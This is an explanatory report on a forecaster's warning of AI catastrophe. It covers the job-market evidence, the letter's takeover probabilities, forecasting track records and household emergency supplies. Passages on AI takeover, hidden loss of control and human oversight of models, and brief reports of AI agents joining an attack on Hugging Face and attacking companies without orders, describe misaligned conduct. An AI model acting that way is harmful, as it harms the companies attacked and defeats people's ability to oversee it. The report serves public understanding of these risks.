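The statement gives a reason that applies even to AI that works as intended. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the warning that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The bank has the same problem with its reviewers on a smaller scale. OpenAI therefore wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

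Constantin notes that the statement doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September even though this hurt it competitively, but a company can't break a limit it hasn't named. A cap on ability would also do little about the bank, whose system only needs to be good at lending. Limiting delegation would take separate rules about which decisions a person must make and how much time that person must have.

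Mowshowitz also opposes a handover, but argues that saying it is "not the plan" is not a plan. If superintelligent systems existed, the pressure to use them would be very strong, and he knows of no stable way to keep people in charge that isn't worse than a handover. The only alternative he sees is not to build such systems. His argument supports Jurkovic's request for a slowdown, but it concerns superintelligence and applies less to the ordinary delegation already under way.

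### Losing a job and being unable to find one

Jurkovic forecasts that most of today's jobs could disappear within a decade and leave a majority of the world unemployed. US employers already eliminate roughly one in ten private-sector jobs each year and create about as many, so a large share of today's jobs will be gone in ten years regardless of AI.

The prediction of mass unemployment is the stronger claim. Statisticians normally use "unemployed" for people who have no job and are looking for one. Fewer than half the world's people have a job now, and the rest include children, students, pensioners and people who care for their families. The forecast makes sense only if it means that most adults who want paid work couldn't get it.

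A simple relation shows how fast the economy would have to change:

hours of work = output / output per hour

For working hours to halve in ten years without a fall in output, output per hour has to double. That takes growth of about 7.2 per cent a year, and more if output rises. In the United States, output per hour has grown by about 2.1 per cent a year on average since the late 1940s. At that rate, it would rise by about 23 per cent in ten years, so hours would fall by less than a fifth even if output didn't grow.

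The forecast is harder to meet because it covers the whole world. About a quarter of the world's workers farm, and many others build, cook, clean or sell things in the street for low wages. Replacing them would require cheap, reliable robots as well as capable software. AI could do all the office work in rich countries without replacing most of the world's workers.

### What the 2026 figures show

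The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. The paper compared occupations by how much of their work generative AI could affect. It found no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

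The 19 per cent figure measures how far employment in the more exposed group of young workers has fallen behind that in the less exposed group, not the share who lost their jobs to AI. If both groups started with 100 workers and the less exposed group grew to 110, the exposed group would now have about 89 workers instead of the 110 it would otherwise have. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring, and less of it from layoffs, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), in *斯坦福研究*. The gap was about 15 per cent in July 2025.

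Huxiu also relays several cautions from the study. The gap is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys, and it shrinks when the researchers account for education. Part of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The results also depend more on the choice of statistical model once the researchers allow for each company's overall hiring. Software companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but the study doesn't establish how much.

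In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to study unemployment. They compared recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with recent graduates in earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no spike in unemployment and no significant rise relative to either of the other two groups. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

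Both results can be true. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead widens the gap in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. That graduate may earn less and have wasted some of their training, but this is a different loss from being unable to find work.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in which only about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6 per cent had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion. Such a survey can't count jobs that employers never advertised, and the payroll data suggest that these account for most of the effect.

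### Plans for the next one to five years

Much less would have to happen for Jurkovic to be right that plans for education, careers and families could fall apart within one to five years. The disruption has already started for some people in occupations exposed to AI. A student who began a four-year computing degree in autumn 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, graduated in 2026 into a job market with fewer openings for beginners.

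Reliance on AI could also spread before AI can do the work. Companies and individuals who expect machines to take over a task stop paying to learn it, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". Huxiu reports that AI now does the searches, first drafts and spreadsheets that beginners used to practise on. A company that saves money this way may have too few experienced staff in ten years, and will then depend on AI more than it intended.

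None of these studies measured whether people are delaying children or marriage because of AI. Long-term insecure work could plausibly have that effect, but the evidence so far concerns hiring in particular occupations, which most people's plans don't depend on.

### Early signs to watch

The 2026 figures can neither confirm nor refute a forecast for 2036, because they describe what employers did with the systems of 2026 and earlier. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse before it can do all of them. Suppose a job consists of ten equally long tasks and AI takes over nine. The worker can then handle ten times as many cases, and may earn more if customers want that many. Once AI can do the tenth task too, the employer no longer needs the worker. Employment figures can therefore be healthy whether or not a collapse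 is coming.

Erik Brynjolfsson himself thinks an AI "job apocalypse" is unlikely, though he expects effects on entry-level jobs, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). His view fits the present evidence better than Jurkovic's forecast does. Several measures would change this assessment if they shifted for a few years in a row. The thresholds in the right-hand column are rough.

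| Measure | Starting point | What would support Jurkovic's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations | No gap comparable to that of young workers | A gap that opens and keeps widening |
| Unemployment of recent US graduates | No significant rise in summer 2026 | A sustained rise relative to older graduates |
| Growth in US output per hour | About 2.1 per cent a year on average since the late 1940s | More than 5 per cent a year |
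| Pay and benefits as a share of US income | Slightly above half in the early 2020s | A fall of a percentage point or more each year |

The last measure isn't comparable with the 60 per cent in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because that figure includes an estimate for the self-employed. It can also fall for reasons other than AI, such as high profits in a few industries. The first measure should be the easiest to follow, because Brynjolfsson and ADP have built a live dashboard of entry-level work, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'It's not going away'*.

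Signs of a handover are harder to find because hardly anyone collects them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, wants AI companies to report to the government how much of their own research they have automated. An organization can also test itself by switching off its AI systems for a week and seeing whether its staff can still do the work.

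## What the letter's probabilities mean

Jurkovic's letter contains two probabilities, for different events and dates. According to Faisal, Jurkovic sees a 5 to 20 per cent chance that an AI takeover or severe disruption of everyday life will stop people from celebrating the holidays in December 2027. He also sees about a 50 per cent chance that humanity will be destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030 if nobody substantially and deliberately slows frontier AI development.

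Faisal attaches that condition only to the 2030 estimate, and Deccan Chronicle's headline gives that estimate without it. Jurkovic may have meant the condition to apply to both estimates, but it would matter less for 2027, because a slowdown agreed in the middle of that year would have only six months to take effect.

### Two different events

The two events can happen together, but either can also happen alone. A blackout that emptied the shops through December 2027 would count towards the first estimate but not the 2030 one, because people could still decide their own future once the power came back. Conversely, AI systems could gain decisive influence over governments and companies during 2027 without anyone noticing, and families would celebrate as usual.

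Mowshowitz lists several moments people can mean when they discuss AI "timelines", including the death of every person, a takeover that everyone can see, and a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The 2027 estimate requires something people would notice by the holidays, but the 2030 estimate could come true at a point of no return that nobody recognized at the time. Even in January 2031, people might disagree about whether it had come true.

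### The yearly risk behind the coin toss

The press accounts give no separate odds for 2028, 2029 and 2030, but the two estimates together limit what those odds can be. Humanity has to get through each year in turn, so the chances of getting through multiply. Let q be the chance of destruction or disempowerment in 2027, and h the chance in each of the next three years if it hasn't happened yet. A 50 per cent risk by the end of 2030 then means

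(1 − q) × (1 − h)³ = 0.5

Jurkovic doesn't say in any of the reports how much of his 2027 estimate is for takeover and how much is for disruption that people would recover from. The table covers the extremes.

| How much of the 2027 estimate counts as destruction or disempowerment | Risk in 2027 (q) | Risk in each year from 2028 to 2030 (h) |
|---|---|---|
| None of it | 0 | about 21 per cent |
| All of it, at the low end | 5 per cent | about 19 per cent |
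| All of it, at the high end | 20 per cent | about 14.5 per cent |

These yearly risks are close to a 90-year-old American man's chance of dying within a year. The risk nearly quadruples in 2028 if the 2027 risk is 5 per cent, but falls slightly if the 2027 risk is 20 per cent.

A rise fits Jurkovic's other writing better. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), posted two weeks before the letter, gives perhaps early 2028 as his median date for superintelligence if there is no slowdown. Someone who expects the danger to peak soon after superintelligence arrives wouldn't spread the risk evenly across the years. A risk of 35 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in each of the next two years would also come to about 50 per cent.

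These figures are approximate. "Similar to that of a coin toss" could reasonably mean 40 to 60 per cent, which would put the yearly risk in the table's first row between 16 and 26 per cent. A hidden loss of control in 2027 would also add to q without disrupting anyone's holidays.

### What a slowdown does to the figure

The coin toss describes a world without a slowdown. The overall risk also depends on s, the chance that a slowdown happens, and r, the risk by the end of 2030 if it does:

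overall risk = (1 − s) × 0.5 + s × r

The reports give no value for either, so the values below are only assumptions.

| Chance of a slowdown (s) | Overall risk if r is 0 | If r is 5 per cent | If r is 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 40 per cent | 41 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 25 per cent | about 28 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 10 per cent | 14 per cent | 26 per cent |

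A reader who accepts Jurkovic's even odds could therefore still put the overall risk at 14 per cent if they are optimistic about governments and companies.

The zero-risk column is unrealistic. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. The 2030 deadline makes a slowdown look better than it may be. If a slowdown postponed superintelligence until 2033, most of the takeover risk would disappear from the 2030 figure, but people would still face it later.

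The difference between 50 per cent and r also doesn't cleanly measure how much a slowdown would help. In his November post, Jurkovic recommends lobbying Washington for a slowdown if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack comes first. If slowdowns mostly follow such incidents, they will mostly happen in worlds where AI is unusually dangerous. Comparing those worlds with safer ones would make slowdowns look less useful than they are, just as comparing hospital patients with healthy people makes hospitals look bad.

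### A number that describes a belief

Jurkovic's numbers are personal probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes something, given what they know. A weather forecaster can check a 30 per cent chance of rain against thousands of similar days, but there is no set of similar cases for the arrival of superintelligence. Two careful people can hold different probabilities without either having made an error in arithmetic.

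A standard way to find someone's personal probability for an event is to offer a choice between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if a coin lands heads. Someone who has no preference gives the event a 50 per cent chance. This method fails for extinction because nobody would be left to collect the prize. Jurkovic raised a similar problem when a commenter on an earlier post about AI timelines proposed a bet on whether superintelligence would arrive by mid-2029. He declined for the time being, saying he wasn't sure such bets made sense when people might not be alive afterwards and money might have lost its value. His reason is fair, but he has not backed the belief with money.

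Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that people should not give such numbers, because a stated probability implies expertise and no established field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. He was responding to Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, but the objection applies to Jurkovic too. It is a good reason not to treat "50 per cent" as a measurement, but a weaker reason for Jurkovic to leave the number out, because some readers would have taken words such as "serious risk" to mean 2 per cent and others 80.

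An estimate can also be accurate but of little use. Such estimates are nicknamed P(doom), and *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. The letter's coin-toss estimate has a similar gap. A government would prepare differently for an engineered disease than for ministers handing decisions to software, and the estimate doesn't show which is more likely.

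### How to judge a one-off forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many experts made predictions too vague to hold them to. His remedy, as Harford describes it, is to define the event by an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Jurkovic gives deadlines, and his 2027 event is fairly easy to recognize, but people could disagree more about what counts as "disempowered."

Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, but a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 either way, so a single one can't turn out well or badly. The score becomes informative over many forecasts, when people can check whether events that someone called 20 per cent likely happened about a fifth of the time.

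The outcome can still help readers choose between Jurkovic and a sceptic. Suppose a reader starts out finding the two equally credible, and the sceptic gives a 1 per cent chance that people cannot celebrate in 2027 and a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030. If the 2027 holidays go ahead, the weight the reader gives Jurkovic's view should fall only slightly, from 50 per cent to between 45 and 49 per cent, because he too thought they would probably go ahead. If 2030 also passes without a slowdown or a catastrophe, the weight should fall to about 34 per cent.

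Smaller events may provide earlier evidence about larger risks, because people can observe them. Tetlock now takes part in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI models forecast disasters caused by AI, ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. If AI became much more capable in 2027 but caused no incident worse than those of 2026, that would be evidence against Jurkovic's warning, while a series of steadily worse incidents would be evidence for it.

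People can also agree on a test beforehand. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that people worried about AI should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 felt basically like June 2025. Valentine compared the way people talk about the danger to a looping tone that always seems to rise. The test is a sensible precaution against repeatedly postponing the date, but Valentine admits that "feels basically like" is hard to pin down. By late 2026, AI agents had already attacked companies without orders, so people could argue that the condition no longer applied. A test that named a measurable harm would leave less room for such arguments.

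### Other people's estimates

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, is one of the specialists whose views are closest to Jurkovic's. Mowshowitz reports that in a November 2026 podcast, Christiano predicted very rapid progress with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. That month he also told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He gave no percentage in either account, and "potential" means only that he thinks a takeover could happen that soon. Mowshowitz presents Christiano's new predictions as a reaction to METR's report on Anthropic, which also influenced Jurkovic, so the two men's predictions are not fully independent evidence.

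Mowshowitz thinks it is realistic, "although unlikely", that humanity could effectively lose control of its future during 2027 or that life could become seriously disrupted. Jurkovic's 2027 estimate covers nearly the same event, and "unlikely" fits 5 to 20 per cent well. The 2027 figure is therefore less unusual in the field than the letter's coin-toss estimate.

Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of doom was "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Faisal attaches a ten-year time frame to this figure, while Harford mentions none. Hubinger more precisely puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next ten years at greater than 10 per cent.

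Larger groups have given lower probabilities, though mostly some years ago. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within a hundred years. The average was about 14 per cent, because a minority gave much higher figures. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, and the AI specialists' was 3 per cent.

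| Who and when | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, November 2026 | Destruction or disempowerment, without a slowdown | End of 2030 | About 50 per cent |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Within three years | "High risk" |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10 per cent |
| Hinton, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years, according to Faisal | About 10 per cent |
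| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Within 100 years | Median 5 per cent |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3 per cent |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38 per cent |
| Tetlock's AI forecasters, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 | Less than 0.5 per cent |

Spreading Hubinger's 10 per cent evenly over ten years gives about 4 per cent by the end of 2030. Jurkovic's figure is about twelve times as high, but it also covers outcomes that people would survive, and it excludes scenarios with a slowdown. His estimate of the chance that everyone dies by 2030 could be much closer to Hubinger's. The researchers' survey set a deadline 93 years later but asked about nearly the same event as Jurkovic's sentence, so different definitions don't explain the gap between its estimate and his.

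The AI forecasters' estimate is recent and has the right deadline. They put the chance by 2050 at less than 5 per cent. The estimate deserves some weight, but nobody can yet know how well AI models predict disasters on that scale.

### Jurkovic's forecasting record

In December 2024, Jurkovic wrote in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* that his median date for AGI was three years away. He defined AGI as an AI system able to do 95 per cent of the remote work that existed in 2022. The post includes a story of how those three years might go, parts of which can be checked.

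| By when | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI scores about 85 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software | Leading models scored a little over 70 per cent on the commonly used version |
| End of 2025 | AI assistants competently do most two-hour software tasks in real work | Roughly true of METR's test tasks, less clearly of everyday work |
| End of 2026 | AI agents competently do coding tasks that take several days | Agents often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more |
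| Late 2026 | The US government locks down the leading AI companies, almost nationalizing them | It had not done so by early December |
| End of 2027 | AGI | Not yet known |

Jurkovic was somewhat early about software but right about the direction, at a time when many people expected much slower progress. He was wrong about the government, which matters for a forecast that depends on whether anyone slows the companies down. He did warn that events matching his story wouldn't be strong evidence for a three-year timeline, because benchmark results and real effects can differ greatly.

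On 12 February 2026, Jurkovic added a note to the post moving his median forecast for AGI to the end of 2029. He wrote that his numerical predictions for 2025 had been "a bit too bullish" and had affected the world less than he expected. On 17 November he moved the median back to about the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and gave METR's report on Anthropic as his main reason.

Jurkovic's 50 per cent chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030 depends heavily on that last revision. In February, he thought AGI about as likely to arrive after 2029 as before it. With those dates, he could have given 50 per cent only if he had expected almost every early arrival of AGI to end badly. He would probably have given a lower number, so a reader who doubts METR's result should lower the estimate as well.

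Other forecasters' dates have moved just as quickly. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Lifland and colleagues report that in August he gave a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November the whole group thought one likely in 2027. Revising a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but when informed people move their medians by a year or two within months, the next revision could easily be as large, in either direction.

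Jurkovic also co-wrote the timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025, with Eli Lifland and the forecasting company FutureSearch. It estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", partly by extrapolating METR's time-horizon measurements. The scenario puts that milestone in March 2027, so nobody can score the forecast yet. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of its time, with events moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Jurkovic deserves some of the credit for this, along with several co-authors.

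Jurkovic's forecasts whose outcomes are known all concern how fast AI improves, and none is about a catastrophe. In his 2024 post, he gave about a 15 per cent chance of nuclear war within ten years, but that period runs until late 2034.

### Why fast progress doesn't settle the risk

Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that what the leaders promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

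Some of the misses were large. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

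AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite, but the two results are compatible. Of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September, only one came true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were all too early, including Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. But the Ledger deliberately picks the loudest claims, often by company leaders, and counts one that comes true a few months late as a miss. Five cases are also too few to judge forecasters in general.

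Todd's results are a good reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low estimates of risk, since they may have assumed that dangerous AI was far away. They aren't evidence that the high estimates are right. The risk by 2030 can be split into two factors:

risk = (chance that AI capable of a catastrophe exists by 2030) × (chance that it then causes one by 2030)

A forecaster who had put the first factor at 20 per cent and the second at 2 per cent would have estimated the risk at 0.4 per cent. If AI then progressed much faster than expected and the forecaster raised the first factor to 90 per cent, the risk would rise to 1.8 per cent. To reach Jurkovic's 50 per cent, the forecaster would also have to raise the second factor to about 56 per cent. Faster progress justifies raising it somewhat, because it leaves less time for safety research, but nothing in Todd's scoring justifies an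 increase that large.

Todd's own results show that AI can become more capable without quickly having large effects. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right even though AI beat their predictions on tests. The example has limits, because the delay comes partly from businesses taking time to adopt new tools, and an AI system that had escaped human control wouldn't need to wait for them.

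How AI systems behave when they have the chance to cause harm is better evidence on the second factor. In July most of the agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's later tests suggest its standard safeguards would have made such behaviour much rarer.

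## Two weeks of food and water, and some cash

Jurkovic advises households to have two weeks of food and water, and some cash, which readers can arrange in a weekend. Faisal and RT en Español apply the two weeks only to the food and water, but Akila News also applies them to the cash, which would mean a much larger sum. Faisal's version is more likely to be right, since Akila's writer misread other parts of the letter. None of the reports gives quantities, but governments have published many such figures.

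### How the advice compares with official guidance

The US government's preparedness site, Ready.gov, recommends smaller supplies than Jurkovic does. Its *Build A Kit* (2025) recommends enough food for "several days" and a gallon of water (3.8 litres) per person per day. *How to Create an Emergency Water Supply*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, recommends at least three days of water and adds, "Try to store a 2-week supply if possible."

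Some states advise residents to prepare for two weeks. Be Ready Utah, a state programme, recommends storing at least 14 gallons of water per person, and Oregon calls its programme "Be 2 Weeks Ready". An earthquake on a fault near Oregon could destroy roads and bridges across the region, so help might take a long time to arrive.

Most European advice covers shorter periods. In March 2025 the European Commission recommended that people be able to manage for 72 hours, partly inspired by German and Nordic plans, according to The Irish Times' *Stockpile 72 hours of supplies in case of disaster or attack* (2025). The Commission published a new framework for those three days on 3 November 2026, the Greek newspaper Ethnos reported in *Κομισιόν* (2026). The Dutch government's Denk vooruit campaign uses the same period in its *Information leaflet on an emergency kit and 72 hours of self-sufficiency*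 (2026). The Danish Emergency Management Agency also recommends three days, to give the authorities time to stabilize the situation and help those in greatest need. Sweden asks for at least a week, and Germany's civil protection office considers ten days ideal and three days a useful start.

| Who gives the advice | How long the supplies should last | Water per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | About two weeks | Not reported |
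| Ready.gov | Several days | 1 gallon (3.8 litres) |
| CDC | At least three days, two weeks if possible | 1 gallon |
| Be Ready Utah | At least two weeks | 1 gallon |
| Denmark | Three days | 3 litres |
| Sweden | At least one week | 3 litres |
| Germany | Ideally ten days | 2 litres |

Jurkovic recommends storing nearly five times as much food and water as the European Union does and twice as much as Sweden does, but no more than Utah or Oregon does. His advice about cash is standard in several countries.

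How long supplies should last depends mainly on how soon outside help would arrive. After an ordinary storm, repair crews and lorries can come from regions the storm missed. Jurkovic fears a failure in many places at once, which is more like Oregon's earthquake, so two weeks of supplies suits the crisis he fears better than three days.

### Water and food for a household of four

At a gallon each per day, four people need

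4 people × 14 days × 1 gallon = 56 gallons, or about 212 litres

A gallon of water weighs 8.3 pounds, so the whole supply weighs about 465 pounds (211 kilograms). It is better to divide it among many small containers, because even a seven-gallon container weighs 58 pounds when full.

The amount depends on what the water is for. Denmark's allowance covers only drinking and preparing food, and is 168 litres for the same household. *Water*, from the small Utah city of Clinton, adds half a gallon per person per day for washing, for a total of 84 gallons (318 litres). According to Ready.gov's *Water* (2021), a normally active person needs about three quarters of a gallon of fluid a day from all drinks, and needs can double in very hot weather. A gallon a day therefore leaves little for washing.

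Many homes already have a reserve of water in the hot-water tank. American tanks commonly hold 40 to 50 gallons, which would last four people 10 to 12 days. If the local supply may be unsafe, Clinton City advises shutting off the incoming valve to keep contaminated water out of the tank. Tankless heaters hold almost no water, so households should check which kind they have before relying on this.

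Bottled water is the simplest choice and costs very roughly $60 for 56 gallons. Tap water costs almost nothing, but it takes some work to store safely. The CDC gives these steps:

1. Wash a food-grade container with soap and rinse it. Never use one that has held bleach, pesticide or another toxic chemical.
2. Mix a teaspoon of unscented household bleach into a quart (about a litre) of water, shake it around the container, wait at least 30 seconds and pour it out.
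3. Let the container dry, fill it with clean water, close it tightly and write the date on it.
4. Keep it somewhere cool and dark, away from petrol and pesticides, and replace the water every six months.

If the supply runs out, a household can treat water that may be unsafe by boiling it for a full minute, or by adding an eighth of a teaspoon of plain bleach per gallon and waiting 30 minutes. Both methods kill most germs, but neither removes chemicals or heavy metals. Ready.gov also advises people not to ration drinking water unless the authorities order it, and to drink what they need today and look for more tomorrow.

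Official lists give less detail about how much food to buy, but Germany's is based on about 2,200 kilocalories per person per day. That is 123,200 kilocalories for four people over 14 days, and the shopping list below comes close. The calories are approximate, and the prices are rough estimates for an American supermarket.

| Food | Amount | Kilocalories | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and pasta | 8 kg | 28,000 | $20 |
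| Oats | 4 kg | 15,000 | $10 |
| Crackers and crispbread | 5 kg | 21,000 | $45 |
| Peanut butter and nuts | 4 kg | 24,000 | $30 |
| Beans | 28 tins | 10,000 | $30 |
| Fish and meat | 28 tins | 6,000 | $55 |
| Fruit and vegetables | 42 tins | 6,000 | $50 |
| Cooking oil | 1.5 litres | 12,000 | $10 |
| Total | | 122,000 | $250 |

Rice and pasta are cheap but need heat and extra water. If a household can't cook, it can soak the oats in cold water and leave out the rice, pasta and oil. The rest of the list still provides about 1,460 kilocalories per person per day, which is too little for most adults in the long run but bearable for two weeks. With a camping stove, the household can cook outdoors.

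A family that eats the oldest tins first and replaces them will waste very little, and will have spent most of the $250 on food it would have bought later anyway. This works only if the family likes the food, which is a good reason to buy more of what is already in the cupboard instead of special survival rations. *Build A Kit* recommends keeping tins cool and dry, storing boxed food in tightly closed containers, and reviewing the kit every year, since needs change as children grow.

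### How much cash

American agencies recommend keeping cash but don't name a sum. *Prepare for the Unexpected* (2022), from the federal disaster agency FEMA, advises having enough for "multiple days" in case a power cut stops cash machines and card readers, and suggests including small notes because shops may not have change. Ready.gov's *Financial Preparedness* (2022) recommends only "a small amount".

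Two European central banks are more precise. The Dutch one suggests €70 for each adult and €30 for each child to cover 72 hours. Sweden's suggests about 1,000 kronor per adult for a week of essential purchases. For two adults and two children, the Dutch figure comes to

2 × €70 + 2 × €30 = €200

Over 14 days, that comes to about €930, while the Swedish figure comes to 4,000 kronor, somewhat less than €400. A family that has already stored its food needs less than the larger sum. For an American household of four, about $300 in notes of $20 or less would be reasonable to cover fuel, medicine and whatever the family forgot to store.

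Keeping much more cash at home is risky because burglars can take it, a fire can destroy it, and many home insurance policies cover only a few hundred dollars of it.

A modest amount of cash can help a lot in an emergency. When a blackout hit several US states in 2003, Gabriella Barthlow, a financial coach near Detroit, had enough cash to buy food for her two children and fill her car, she recalls in NerdWallet's *How to Prepare for Your Next Emergency*. Cash is less useful in shops whose tills and fuel pumps need electricity, so it supplements stored food rather than replacing it.

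### Medicines and the rest of the list

The press accounts of the letter mention only food, water and cash, but for many families medicine is more urgent than any of these after the first few days. According to *Build A Kit*, about half of all Americans take a prescription medicine every day, and an emergency can make it hard to find an open pharmacy. Insurers often limit how early patients can refill a prescription, so people who depend on a medicine should ask their doctor or pharmacist about a larger supply. People who use insulin also need a way to keep it cool, and anyone who relies on electric medical equipment needs a plan for powering it.

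The other items on the Ready.gov list are mostly cheap:

- a battery-powered or hand-cranked radio, a torch and spare batteries
- a first aid kit, a manual can opener, and a wrench or pliers for turning off the gas or water
- local maps on paper, a whistle, and a phone charger with a backup battery
- soap, rubbish bags and other hygiene supplies
- infant formula, nappies and pet food where needed
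- a warm blanket or sleeping bag for each person
- copies of identity papers, insurance policies and bank records

The radio matters more in Jurkovic's scenario than in most others, because an attack on networks could cut off phones and the internet when people need instructions. The bank records might matter too, because a recent paper statement helps a customer show how much was in an account if an intruder alters the balance.

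A radio, torch, batteries and basic first aid kit cost perhaps $60. Bottled water for $60 and food for $250 bring the family's spending to about $370. It also keeps $300 in cash.

### Which dangers the supplies would help with

The stock covers food and drink, but not heating, during a failure of services that lasts up to two weeks, whether an AI agent, a criminal or a winter storm causes it. Cold caused most of the deaths in the 2021 Texas storm, so blankets would have saved more lives there than tinned food. Another 19 people died from carbon monoxide, which generators, barbecues and camping stoves give off, making them unsafe to run indoors.

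The case for two weeks of supplies is less obvious in an epidemic, because COVID lasted much longer. American health officials recommended this amount when they were preparing for pandemic influenza, according to an archived *Pandemic Flu Preparedness Checklist*. Horry County's *Pandemic*, from South Carolina, explains that people may be unable to reach a shop or may find it out of stock. A family with supplies can stay at home for the first fortnight, while scientists work out how the disease spreads, or can isolate when someone falls ill. After that, it depends on farms, lorries and shops, so the supplies would help only briefly if a biological weapon kept people indoors for months.

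The supplies would not help with the other things Jurkovic fears. Families who permanently lose their income need a new one, and two weeks of food would barely delay the problem. If AI systems took over, they would control the institutions that people rely on to restore normal life, so there would be no recovery to wait for.

### Other people's preparations

Andreas Stuhlmüller, chief executive of the AI research company Elicit, had already given similar advice, which Landymore reported in October 2026. His list was longer than Jurkovic's: "a few weeks of spending in cash", weeks of water and food, a hand-cranked radio, a Starlink terminal for satellite internet, and a battery, generator and solar panels. Landymore calls the recommendations paranoid, though most of the cheaper items are also on Ready.gov's list.

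Stuhlmüller's advice differs from Jurkovic's mainly in cost. The average American household spends about $1,500 a week, so three weeks of spending in cash would be about $4,500. Much of that normally goes on rent, loans and insurance, which people rarely pay in cash and could probably pay late if the banks were down. The generator, battery and solar panels could easily cost several thousand dollars more. They make sense for someone with medical equipment to run, but for most households they are a poor use of money compared with water and a blanket.

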